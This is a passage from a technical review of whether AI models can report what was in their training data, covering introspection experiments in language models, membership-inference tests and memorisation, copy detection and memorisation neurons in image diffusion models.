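These results may conflict less than they seem to. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network can represent a property of one answer while it processes the prompt, but that no single calculation represents a tendency across many situations. If so, a network can't answer "Which pictures were in your training data?", because that would require a record of the whole of training. It has a better chance with "Was this picture in your training data?", since processing the picture could bring up whatever familiarity the network has with it.

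Some language models show a limited ability to detect changes in their own activity. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* had presented the work in October 2025. Lindsey recorded the internal activity that a text in capital letters produced, subtracted the activity for a control text, and added the difference to the model's activity in another conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They did so before the concept had affected their written output, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

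Lindsey distinguishes accurate reports from grounded ones, which would change if the internal state they describe were different. By this standard, a chatbot's correct answer about a famous photograph may not be grounded.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains part of how this detection works in open models. Features that respond to the disturbance suppress other features that promote the default answer "No". Google's Gemma 3 27B never claimed to detect an injection when there was none, whereas the version without chat training claimed one about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A chatbot's "I can't tell what was in my training data" could likewise be a trained habit that hides some usable information.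 But an injected concept is a strong, artificial disturbance, and a photograph used once in training may not cause a comparable one.

A closer parallel to membership is whether a model can report what it learned in training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen3 to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much the noise and price of a washing machine mattered. At one point in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model's training did not include the descriptions. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour well before the model can describe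 the change. These preferences also affected many training examples, unlike a photograph that appears once.

### Recognising an entity and recognising a training example

The closest known thing to a membership representation in a language model is a feature for familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

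Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated one feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated another. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller chat model refuse to answer almost all questions, and strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist.

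This result meets most of the requirements for a representation, but the thing represented is whether the model can recall facts about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by the model's answers, so they did not need to know which documents it had trained on. A model may recall a lot about Michael Jordan without having trained on a given article about him. It may also have trained once on a page about a minor player and be unable to recall anything from it.

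A system that accepts images could recognise the Eiffel Tower in a photograph taken this morning, which cannot have been in its training data. If it then replied that it had seen the picture before, the reply would be false, though the data probably included other photographs of the tower. Conversely, the system may not recognise an unknown illustrator's style or name even if several of her drawings were in the data.

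Unlike membership in the training data, the familiarity of a name is also useful for a network to track during training. Familiar and obscure names both occur in the training text, and telling them apart probably helps the network predict whether a specific fact will follow.

### Asking the model and checking the answer

Most published work on membership in language models measures the model from outside, without asking it anything. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually clean experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, and replaced some of the text with new documents, using a coin flip to choose one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the resulting model with the original, which had been trained on the same data apart from the replaced text.

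Seeing a document once in training made the model assign it a higher probability on average, but the difference was rarely large enough for even an auditor with access to exact probabilities to identify a particular document. After the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained. A chatbot asked whether it had trained on a document would need a stronger signal than this to answer more accurately than the auditor.

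The more often a sentence appears in a model's training data, the more evidence of it there should be to find in the model. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) argues that membership in web-scale data is a matter of degree. Asking only whether a sentence was in the data treats one exposure the same as a thousand. The paper compares two families of open models whose training data is public, so researchers can count how often a sentence appears in each family's data.

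A model's ability to recite a text does not prove that the text was in its training data either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), sequences that a model had been able to complete were filtered out of the training data, and a model could still complete such text word for word. The filters looked for overlapping runs of words, so other material that pointed to the missing text could remain. Completion and membership in the training data still overlapped heavily, so recitation is good evidence of membership.

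A convincing membership report would have to be more accurate than another model's answers to the same questions, with the same public information available to both. Binder and colleagues define introspection with a stricter comparison, in which the other model also receives the first model's training data. That suits questions about behaviour, but here it would defeat the purpose, because the other model could simply look up the answer. The relevant quantity for a model $A$ and a comparison model $B$ is

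$$\text{advantage} = \text{accuracy of } A \text{ about } A\text{'s data} - \text{accuracy of } B \text{ about } A\text{'s data}$$

If $A$ and $B$ are each right about 70% of a set of pictures, half of them members, both may be relying on the pictures' fame, age or style, and $A$'s answers are no evidence that it has access to its own training. The best choice of $B$ would be a model nearly identical to $A$ and trained on the same data except the test pictures, because Song and colleagues' results show how easily similarity between models can be mistaken for self-knowledge.

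The test would be stricter still if a developer took pairs of similar pictures, flipped a coin to choose which one of each pair to use in training, and later asked the system which one it had trained on. No public information could predict the coin flips, so an outside model would be right half the time on average. At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the test would need about 200 pairs to detect an accuracy of 60% and about 4,900 to detect 52%. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on a commercial image system.

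The tester would also have to know what tools the system could use. A chatbot with a searchable index of its training data could pass easily, and an artist would find its answers more useful than anything available today. But the answers would come from the index, so the image model would not need to represent which images were in the training data.

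## When training stores a particular image, and when it does not

A chatbot's claim that it trained on a photograph is hard to check. A near copy is better evidence, because anyone who has the original can compare the two. If an image generator produces a near copy of a photograph that neither the prompt nor a web search supplied, training must have stored much of that photograph in the weights. Storing a particular training image closely enough for the model to produce a near copy of it is called *memorisation*.

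### Scoring a copy

The simplest score compares pixels. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used the distance

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching colour values in the two pictures and $d$ is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02, and Carlini and colleagues counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "A Photograph of Barack Obama", the result was more than 0.3 from every training image. It therefore didn't count as a copy, although anyone would recognise him.

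Pixel distance can wrongly flag pictures as copies when they share little except a plain background. This happened often with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training images. Nearly everything within 0.05 of a training image was a blue sky or a green landscape. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A real copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away. For this dataset, Carlini and colleagues therefore checked whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the 50 nearest. Pixel distance can also miss a copy that is shifted or recoloured, because its pixels can differ greatly from the original's.

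Copy-detection networks handle such changes better. One of them, SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), is trained to turn a picture and an altered version of it into similar vectors. The similarity score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is 1 when a picture is compared with itself. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues compared ten detectors on ten datasets. SSCD did best on artificial copies, some of which they made by pasting an object from one photograph into another.

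A single score for the whole picture has trouble with collages. Suppose a generated picture $G$ contains a car from training image $A$ and a tree from training image $B$. If the score behaves like a distance $D$, then

$$D(A,B)\le D(A,G)+D(G,B)$$

so $G$ can't be very close to both unless $A$ and $B$ are close to each other, and they may have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues got around this by splitting the vectors into parts and using the best match between corresponding parts. A network called DINO did slightly better than SSCD overall with this method, but they used SSCD for their largest search because it was much faster.

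### Copying in the models of 2022

The best-known count of stored images is for Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared many times in its training data, since these seemed the most likely to be stored. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all. A prompt normally gives a different picture with each seed, so they suspected a copy if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to each other. They then compared the suspected copies with the training images.

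The researchers found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within a distance of 0.15. Checking the 1,000 top-ranked pictures by eye, they found 13 more copies outside that distance. That makes 107, or about one for every 3,300 captions, even though they had chosen captions likely to produce copies. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person, and the rest were mainly products, logos and posters.

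Carlini and colleagues repeated the search on Google's Imagen with the 1,000 most duplicated captions and found 23 copies. They call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 350,000 captions used for Stable Diffusion included many with fewer duplicates. In a more informative test, they tried to recover training images that were unlike any others. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, none of which had a duplicate in the training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

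Somepalli and colleagues took 9,000 random captions from a subset of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data, generated pictures from them, and searched 12 million training images for the closest matches. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity score above 0.5 with their closest match.

Somepalli and colleagues chose that threshold because they saw a lot of copying above it. It does not mean that half the picture is a copy. Some pictures repeated a sofa and the wall behind it with only the painting changed, while others repeated only a background. But pictures that are merely alike can also score above 0.5. When the team tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores reached 0.65 without any exact copies. Peacocks and theatre curtains scored especially high, probably because one photograph of a theatre curtain looks much like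 another. Researchers also use a stricter threshold of 0.75. In tests by SSCD's developers, 90% of the pairs above it were effectively copies.

The 1.88% is therefore a rate of strong resemblance, which helps to explain why it is about sixty times the rate that Carlini and colleagues found. It also leaves out copies of images outside the 12 million searched, which were less than 0.6% of the training data. The search missed the original of a generated version of *The Scream*, for example, though a larger subset contained it.

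Much of what Stable Diffusion stores seems to be layout. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) examined 61 images that Stable Diffusion had memorised and found that only 5 had a generated picture that closely matched them pixel by pixel. By a coarser measure that keeps five numbers per picture, 31 of the 61 had a close match, but so did 11 pictures in a comparison group. Lists of prompts from earlier research also suggest that the model often stores layout. Of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 86 are labelled as giving exact copies and 229 as giving copies of a template, with different colours or textures. The figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are 4 and 215. The prompts were selected and some of the labels are wrong, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary user would get a copy.

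These rates aren't reliable estimates for the image models of 2025 and 2026. Removing duplicates from the training data should lower the rate, while larger networks and longer training should raise it, and the net effect is hard to guess. Recent research often still uses the old models, as *The Null Is the Hard Part* does. Outsiders can recognise when a closed model copies a picture they already have, but without the training data they can't calculate a rate comparable to those for Stable Diffusion. Several of the researchers who tested Imagen worked at Google, which built it.

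### Why some images are stored

Duplication in the training data is the clearest cause of a model storing a particular image. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data, although they had searched among duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues started from random captions and found the same tendency. Training images that matched an output with a similarity score above 0.5 had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image.

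Captions matter too, and the mathematics shows how the two causes combine. At the start of generation the input is almost pure noise, so the prompt is the only guide to the picture. If training picture $x_i$ appears $k_i$ times with caption $c$, the guess that minimises the loss is the average

$$\hat x_0=\frac{\sum_i k_i\,x_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

This average is a blur when a thousand different photographs share the caption, but if the caption always comes with the same photograph, the average is that photograph. A real network can't learn a separate answer for every caption, so it mostly relies on what similar captions have in common. But if one caption and one picture appear together hundreds of times, storing the pair reduces the loss noticeably.

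This may explain why Stable Diffusion returned an almost exact copy of a portrait for the name "Ann Graham Lotz" but a new picture for Barack Obama, who appears in many different photographs on the web. It also fits the lack of copying in the ImageNet model, where each label covers about a thousand photographs. A distinctive caption does not seem to be enough without repetition, since Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 unusual images.

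An image generator can reproduce a training image when prompted with a different image's caption. Somepalli and colleagues used image captions as prompts, and none of the copies they found matched the image whose caption they had used. When they added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, about 20% of the results contained the same sofa from the training data, presumably because many shops had used the phrase in captions for different prints shown above the sofa.

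Small datasets also lead to copying. Somepalli and colleagues trained models on photographs of celebrities' faces. With 300 faces, most outputs were extremely similar to a training image. With 3,000, there were obvious copies, but far fewer. With the full dataset, the outputs were no closer to the training images than the training images were to each other.

Larger networks have more room to store pictures. Imagen had 2 billion weights against Stable Diffusion's 890 million, and Carlini and colleagues think its size and its longer training on less data helped it to memorise unduplicated images. LoRA adapts a finished model by training only small add-on matrices, and memorisation also grows with the size of those matrices, according to the survey of earlier work in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026).

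Removing duplicates from the training data only partly reduces copying. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained a new model, and the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986. Some pictures seem easier to store than others. A diffusion model memorised 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, and a GAN, an older kind of image generator, memorised 361. The two models had 244 of these images in common, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

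### How guidance turns a stored image into a near copy

Even if the weights store a picture, the model may not produce a close copy of it. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, argue that classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt, is a major cause of close copying. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 50 pictures for each of 436 prompts, many of them known to produce copies, and tracked the unfinished pictures through 50 denoising steps. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision.

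At any step, the predicted noise also implies a guess $\hat x_0$ at the finished picture. Consider the first step, when the grid holds only the starting noise $x_T$. With an empty prompt, the network has nothing to go on, and its best guess is the average $\mu$ of all training pictures. With a memorised prompt, its guess is close to the stored picture $x$. Guidance at weight $w$ combines the two guesses in the same way as it combines the noise predictions:

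$$\hat x_0\approx\mu+w\,(x-\mu)$$

Kim and colleagues found that the prediction with an empty prompt was almost exactly the starting noise, which makes $\mu$ negligible and leaves $\hat x_0\approx w\,x$. At $w=1$, the guess is the stored picture. At the usual $w=7.5$, every value in the picture is multiplied by 7.5, so a stored value of 0.4 at one position in the grid becomes 3.

The measurements roughly agree with this. Memorised prompts shifted the first prediction largely in the direction of the stored picture, with a median cosine similarity of 0.75, where 1 would be exact. With guidance, the first prediction had a larger error for memorised prompts than for ordinary ones, because it moved in the right direction but too far. This is also why the size of the prompt's effect can help detect memorisation.

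The software then uses the exaggerated guess to build the next grid, so that grid contains too much of the stored picture. Runs with different seeds differ only in their starting noise, which fades too early. Their grids come to look alike, so the network makes similar predictions for them, and the grids become even more alike. With an ordinary prompt, the grids stay different and the runs end in different pictures.

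To measure this, Kim and colleagues described each unfinished picture as a mixture of the stored picture $x$ and the starting noise $x_T$, $x_t\approx a\,x+b\,x_T$. If the network predicted the stored picture perfectly and there were no guidance, $a$ would follow $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $b$ would follow $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. With guidance, $a$ rose faster than this for memorised prompts and $b$ fell to zero too soon. The total amount by which $a$ exceeded $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ had a correlation of 0.92 with the final copying score.

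The finished copy does not keep the exaggerated contrast, probably because the subject becomes clear from the unfinished picture itself as the noise falls. The predictions with and without the prompt then move closer together, so guidance has a smaller difference to multiply.

Kim and colleagues call memorisation a "deterministic outcome" of the early overshoot, which is too strong. A high correlation is partly built into the measurements, because their copying score averages two SSCD scores, one for similarity to the training image and one for similarity between seeds. Pictures that contain a lot of $x$ and little of the starting noise are therefore bound to score high. Better evidence comes from an intervention they cite, a method by Jain and colleagues, also from 2025, that prevents copies by switching guidance off for the early steps and on again later.

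Guidance also cannot explain how the picture got into the weights. Training stores it there, and guidance then makes a near copy more likely. Without guidance, Kim and colleagues found that the error was lower for memorised prompts than for ordinary ones at every stage they plotted, as one would expect if the network had fitted those pictures closely in training.

### Different training images, the same output

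Most pictures a generator produces don't closely match any training image. In those cases, the model may have learned only what its training images have in common. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* by training pairs of networks on different photographs from the same collection.

The researchers used uncaptioned pictures of celebrity faces, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. After removing near duplicates, they drew two sets of equal size with no picture in common and trained a network of the same design on each. They then had both networks generate images from the same starting noise and compared the results. They repeated this with sets of 1 to 100,000 pictures.

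| Pictures in each set | What the two networks produced from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies, each from the network's own training set |
| 1,000 | Pictures that resembled a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new pictures, unlike the images in either set |

With 100,000 pictures, the two networks shared no training images but drew almost the same face. Their average error on training images also matched their error on unseen images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the same agreement with photographs of bedrooms and with a different network design. But in one example, the two runs diverged about halfway through and produced different faces.

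Suppose an auditor receives one of these faces and must say whether the network trained on set $S_1$ or set $S_2$. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing picture $y$ are

$$\frac{P(S_1\mid y)}{P(S_2\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid S_1)}{P(y\mid S_2)}\times\frac{P(S_1)}{P(S_2)}$$

If the two networks are equally likely to produce $y$, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. More pictures of this kind would show that the network trained on faces, and perhaps on celebrities' faces, but not which half of the collection it used. If a user asked for "an image from your training set" and the network produced such a face, the user would learn nothing about any particular photograph.

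A record of individual images would not help the network here either. If two networks trained on different images do almost the same calculation, that calculation cannot depend much on which images were used. A slight dependence could remain, and an auditor with access to the network might detect it in the network's errors on individual images.

It is less clear why the networks agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the networks remove noise by breaking a picture into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and smooth areas, then shrinking the weak patterns and keeping the strong ones. The design of the network seems to favour this method, which suits photographs. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, the network did much worse, even though a perfect denoiser could have unscrambled them and done as well as before.

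This explanation may not hold for newer designs such as transformers. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports it for convolutional networks, the kind Kadkhodaie and colleagues used, but reports that transformers do not appear to be biased toward the same patterns. Different transformers might still produce similar images for another reason.

The experiment also differs greatly from a commercial image generator. The networks had at most a few million weights, and the data had no near duplicates and no captions. The lack of captions may be the most important difference, because a distinctive caption can single out one picture among hundreds of millions. For that prompt, the model is in much the same position as the network that trained on a single face. The same generator could therefore behave like the 100,000-picture networks for most prompts and copy a training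 image for a few.

### Time to learn and time to memorise

The number of training images is only part of the explanation, because a network that produces new pictures might start copying its training images if it were trained for longer. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked when networks became able to generate new faces and when they began to copy. They used training sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

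Their main network, with 4 million weights, needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, whatever the size of the training set. It started producing copies after roughly 300 steps per training picture, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and about 5 million for 16,384. Between these two stages, the network produces good new pictures and no copies, and this period is longer for larger training sets. By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 pictures starts to copy before it can produce good faces.

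Larger training sets take proportionally longer to memorise, even when each picture has come up equally often after a given number of steps. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step. They ran this test because the number of repetitions could have explained when copying began in their other runs. For all but the smallest sets, those runs used 512 pictures per step, and copying began after 300 steps per picture in the set. Each picture had therefore come up about 150,000 times by then, whatever the size of the set.

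Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions before irregular ones. The function that fits the training images perfectly has a smooth part, which describes faces in general and hardly depends on the particular sample, and a jagged part, which contains the individual pictures. In a simplified network that they could analyse exactly, the error along each direction shrinks as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time and $\lambda$ is the speed for that direction. The speeds fall into two groups. The fast group accounts for learning what faces look like, and its speeds do not depend on the number of pictures. The slow group accounts for memorising, and it gets slower as pictures are added. If there are too many pictures for the network's size, the network can't memorise them however long it trains.

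Bonnaire and colleagues write that memorisation is not due to repetition. This is compatible with the evidence on duplicates because their experiment repeats every picture equally. If one picture appears a hundred times and the rest appear once, that picture has a hundred times the weight of any other in the average that the network is learning. This changes the target, and the network can reduce its loss by fitting that picture long before it could fit the others.

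The step counts can't be applied to large generators, because Bonnaire and colleagues used networks with only 1 to 16 million weights and a basic training method. With Adam, the method most developers use, both times were much shorter in their tests on artificial data. Wider networks also reached both stages sooner. Still, the pattern fits Stable Diffusion 1, which was trained on most images only a few times. It learned to generate good images but stored few of the ones it was trained on. Most of those it stored had many duplicates in the training data.

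### Storage without a label

A near copy shows that the weights store a picture, but the model need not represent that the picture was in its training data. The networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on a single face produce that face from noise without needing an internal variable that marks it as a training image. Stable Diffusion also needs no such variable to reproduce a stored photograph from a caption. It has learned to remove noise in a way that leads to the photograph, just as it has learned to draw a dog when the prompt mentions one.

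The signs of copying described so far come from comparisons made outside the network. Carlini and colleagues compared 500 pictures from different seeds, but the network generates each picture without access to the others. The sampling software also calculates the size of the prompt's effect by comparing two separate predictions. A network could still carry some internal sign of a memorised prompt during a single prediction, but finding one would require measuring its internal activity.

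Even if a model produces no copy of a picture, the picture may have been in its training data, and the model may have stored some information about it. Carlini and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had models fill in each one 5,000 times. The best reconstructions were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on the image. But to pick out the best ones, the researchers had to compare the model's error on each attempt with the error of another model that had not trained on the image.

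## Signals of memorisation inside the network

A memorised prompt has an unusual effect on the network from the first denoising step, before there is any picture to compare with the training data. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the network's predictions and internal activity. Most used the same 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, which Webster collected in 2023 and which produce a mixture of exact and template copies.

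### The size of the prompt's effect

*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a memorised prompt gives nearly the same picture with every seed. With ordinary prompts, the starting noise set by the seed has more influence, and even different prompts often give pictures with a similar layout and colours when the seed is the same. A memorised prompt must therefore be overriding the noise.

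To measure this, they took the network's predictions with and without the prompt at each step and averaged the size of the difference:

$$d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\rVert$$

Here $K$ is the number of denoising steps in the average, and the double bars mean the length of the vector. A large $d$ suggests a memorised prompt. Guidance multiplies this same difference, so the software has already calculated it and the test adds almost no computation.

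Wen and colleagues compared the 500 memorised prompts with 2,000 others, divided evenly among LAION captions, captions from the photograph collection COCO, prompts from the website Lexica, and random strings. Their main measure was the share of memorised prompts the test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others (the true-positive rate at 1% false positives). The test caught 76.0% in about 0.2 seconds using one seed and only the first denoising step. It caught 94.4% using the first ten steps, and 98.8% using ten steps and 32 seeds. A method that compared finished pictures from 16 seeds, much as Carlini and colleagues had done, caught 52.3% and took about 40 seconds.

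The same quantity can show which words are responsible for the copying. Wen and colleagues calculated how strongly each token's vector affected the size of the difference. In their examples, changing the two most influential tokens largely stopped the copying, whereas extensive changes to the others did not. Some of the influential tokens were symbols or seemingly trivial words, so the model had apparently linked the picture to particular strings rather than to the caption's meaning.

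This is good evidence that the model has stored something, but the sampling software calculates $d$ outside the model. Guidance uses the difference only to push the picture in a certain direction, and no part of the system uses the length of that push as a sign that the picture is familiar.

### What the size misses

Asthana and Belagiannis argue that the size of the difference reliably indicates memorisation only when there is a lot of noise. They treat the model's probabilities as a landscape in which the height at each possible picture is the logarithm of its probability, and a stored picture is a sharp peak. Reversing the sign of the network's noise prediction and scaling it gives the slope, which points uphill.

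Suppose the peak has the shape of a bell curve, with width $\sigma_i$ in direction $i$. At a point that lies a distance $v_i$ from the top in each direction, the steepness is

$$\lVert s\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{v_i}{\sigma_i^2}\right)^2}$$

If the peak has the same width in every direction (the isotropic case), the steepness is the distance from the top divided by $\sigma^2$, so at a given distance a steep slope means a narrow peak. If the widths differ (the anisotropic case), the steepness also depends on the point's direction from the top. A peak that is narrow in some directions can have a gentle slope along its broad side, so a test of steepness alone may miss it.

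Asthana and Belagiannis estimated the curvature in Stable Diffusion for a random prompt and found that it was nearly equal in all directions at high noise but much less even at low noise. The size of the prompt's effect was also less informative about memorisation at low noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distributions for memorised and ordinary prompts, where 0 means no difference, was 0.166 at high noise and 0.022 at low noise.

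At low noise they therefore measure direction. Late in the generation of a copy, the predictions with and without the prompt should both lead towards the stored picture, so the prompt only adds a push in the direction the network was already taking. An ordinary prompt is more likely to push in some other direction. Their score combines the two signs:

$$M=\gamma_1\cos\!\left(\Delta_1,\;\epsilon_\theta(x_T,1,\varnothing)\right)+\gamma_2\lVert\Delta_T\rVert,\qquad \Delta_t=\epsilon_\theta(x_T,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T,t,\varnothing)$$

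The weights are $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Both terms use the pure starting noise $x_T$, but for the first term the software gives the network a step number that normally means almost no noise is left.

This makes the test fast, but it fits poorly with the explanation. The argument about direction applies to a nearly finished picture that is close to a stored one, and pure noise is not close to any picture. The score may work for a related reason, but the theory does not show that it does.

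The score improves detection. The table shows the share of memorised prompts that each method catches at a 1% false-positive rate. It includes a 2025 method by Jeon and colleagues that estimates the sharpness of the peak more directly.

| Method | SD 1.4, one seed | SD 1.4, four seeds | SD 2.0, one seed | SD 2.0, four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 89.6% | 94.4% | 73.9% | 87.6% |
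| Jeon and colleagues | 90.8% | 98.2% | 74.0% | 89.5% |
| Asthana and Belagiannis | 93.5% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 89.0% |

The gain over size alone is between 1.4 and 5.2 percentage points. With four seeds, the new score performs about as well as Jeon and colleagues' method and runs at least five times faster on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Like $d$, it compares separate predictions from outside the network.

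### Attention to particular words

A sign of memorisation that exists during a single prediction is a better candidate for an internal variable, because later layers could use it. One place to look is cross-attention, which blends the prompt's vectors into the image grid using weights that add up to 100% at each position.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, compared cross-attention weights for memorised prompts and for 500 ordinary prompts written by GPT-4. The text encoder puts a start marker before each prompt, and an end marker and padding after it. Because the encoder reads from left to right, the vector for the start marker contains nothing about the prompt, while the vectors for the end marker and padding summarise it.

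With ordinary prompts, the start marker received more than 80% of the weight on average, and its share grew as the picture took shape. With memorised prompts, much of the weight stayed on a few words or on the summary until the end. Prompts that produced exact copies put more weight on the summary, which is different for every prompt, while those that copied a template put more on words shared by a group of prompts.

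To turn this into a score, Ren and colleagues calculated the entropy of the weights:

$$E=-\sum_i \bar a_i\log\bar a_i$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average weight on token $i$. Entropy is zero if one token gets all the weight, and it is highest if every token gets the same. Late in generation, memorised prompts have the higher entropy, because ordinary prompts leave nearly all the weight on the start marker.

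Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, found that at the last step of generation, copied patches of a picture gave much more weight to the final text token than other patches did. This can show which part of a picture is copied, which is useful when the model has memorised a background and generated the rest anew.

The attention pattern also affects the result. When Ren and colleagues blocked the summary and increased the weight on the start marker, the average similarity to the training image fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. But all prompts influence the picture through cross-attention, so the change affects more than copying. When they used only the start marker and greatly increased its weight, the pictures could lose the identity and appearance of celebrities named in the prompt.

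Detection results for the attention method vary widely. In Ren and colleagues' own test, a score from one layer at the first step detected 98.0% of memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 97.7% on 2.0, at 3% false positives. In Asthana and Belagiannis's comparison, which uses figures from Jeon and colleagues, the method detected 11.6% and 0% at 1% false positives.

The stricter limit can't fully explain the drop, because the chance that a memorised prompt scores higher than an ordinary one does not depend on any limit, and it also fell, from 0.993 to 0.846 on version 1.4. The ordinary prompts in the later test came from several sources, whereas GPT-4's prompts may have been unusually alike in length and wording. If so, part of the original success came from the choice of comparison prompts.

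### The dispute over memorisation neurons

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, claim that a few neurons, or even one, are often responsible for memorising a training image. They searched the layers that produce the vectors which cross-attention blends. For each neuron they recorded its average activity $\mu$ on ordinary prompts and the standard deviation $\sigma$. They then scored its activity $a$ on a memorised prompt as

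$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The NeMo method first switches off neurons with a $z$ above 5 or below −5. It gradually relaxes this limit, and also switches off the most active neurons in each layer, until different seeds no longer lead to unusually similar first predictions. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and its final list contains only those that bring the similarity back.

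The lists had a median of 4 neurons for prompts that gave exact copies and 21 for prompts that gave template copies. For 28 of the exact-copy prompts, the list had only one neuron. Switching off the listed neurons reduced the median similarity between the exact copies and their training images from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.80. Switching off up to 750 neurons hardly changed the overall quality of pictures from other prompts.

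However, these neurons seem to respond to particular subjects, whereas a neuron that marked membership would respond to training images of every kind. One is associated with pictures of people and another with podcast covers, and together these two account for 17% of the prompts that gave exact copies. Two more are involved in copying templates for iPhone cases.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also acknowledge that the neurons only trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Deactivating the neurons can therefore stop the copying without removing the parts that produce it.

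*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the images remain in the network after copying is disabled. The researchers first disabled copying with NeMo or with Wanda, a method that removes 1% of the weights in certain other layers. They then adjusted the prompt's vectors in 50 small steps, each of which reduced the network's error on the known training image. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words. The researchers counted an image as copied if at least one of ten seeds gave a similarity above 0.7.

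| Images and treatment | Copied with the original prompt | Copied with adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, network unchanged | 0% | 0% |

Before either treatment, the model copied 98% of the memorised images. The results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar, with the share copied after NeMo rising from 6% to 100%.

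The adjusted vectors could themselves carry the picture into the network. They contain more numbers than the compressed picture, and with more than 500 adjustments the method can reproduce an arbitrary image. But 50 adjustments were not enough for images that the model had not memorised (last row of the table), so the treated networks must still have contained much of the memorised images.

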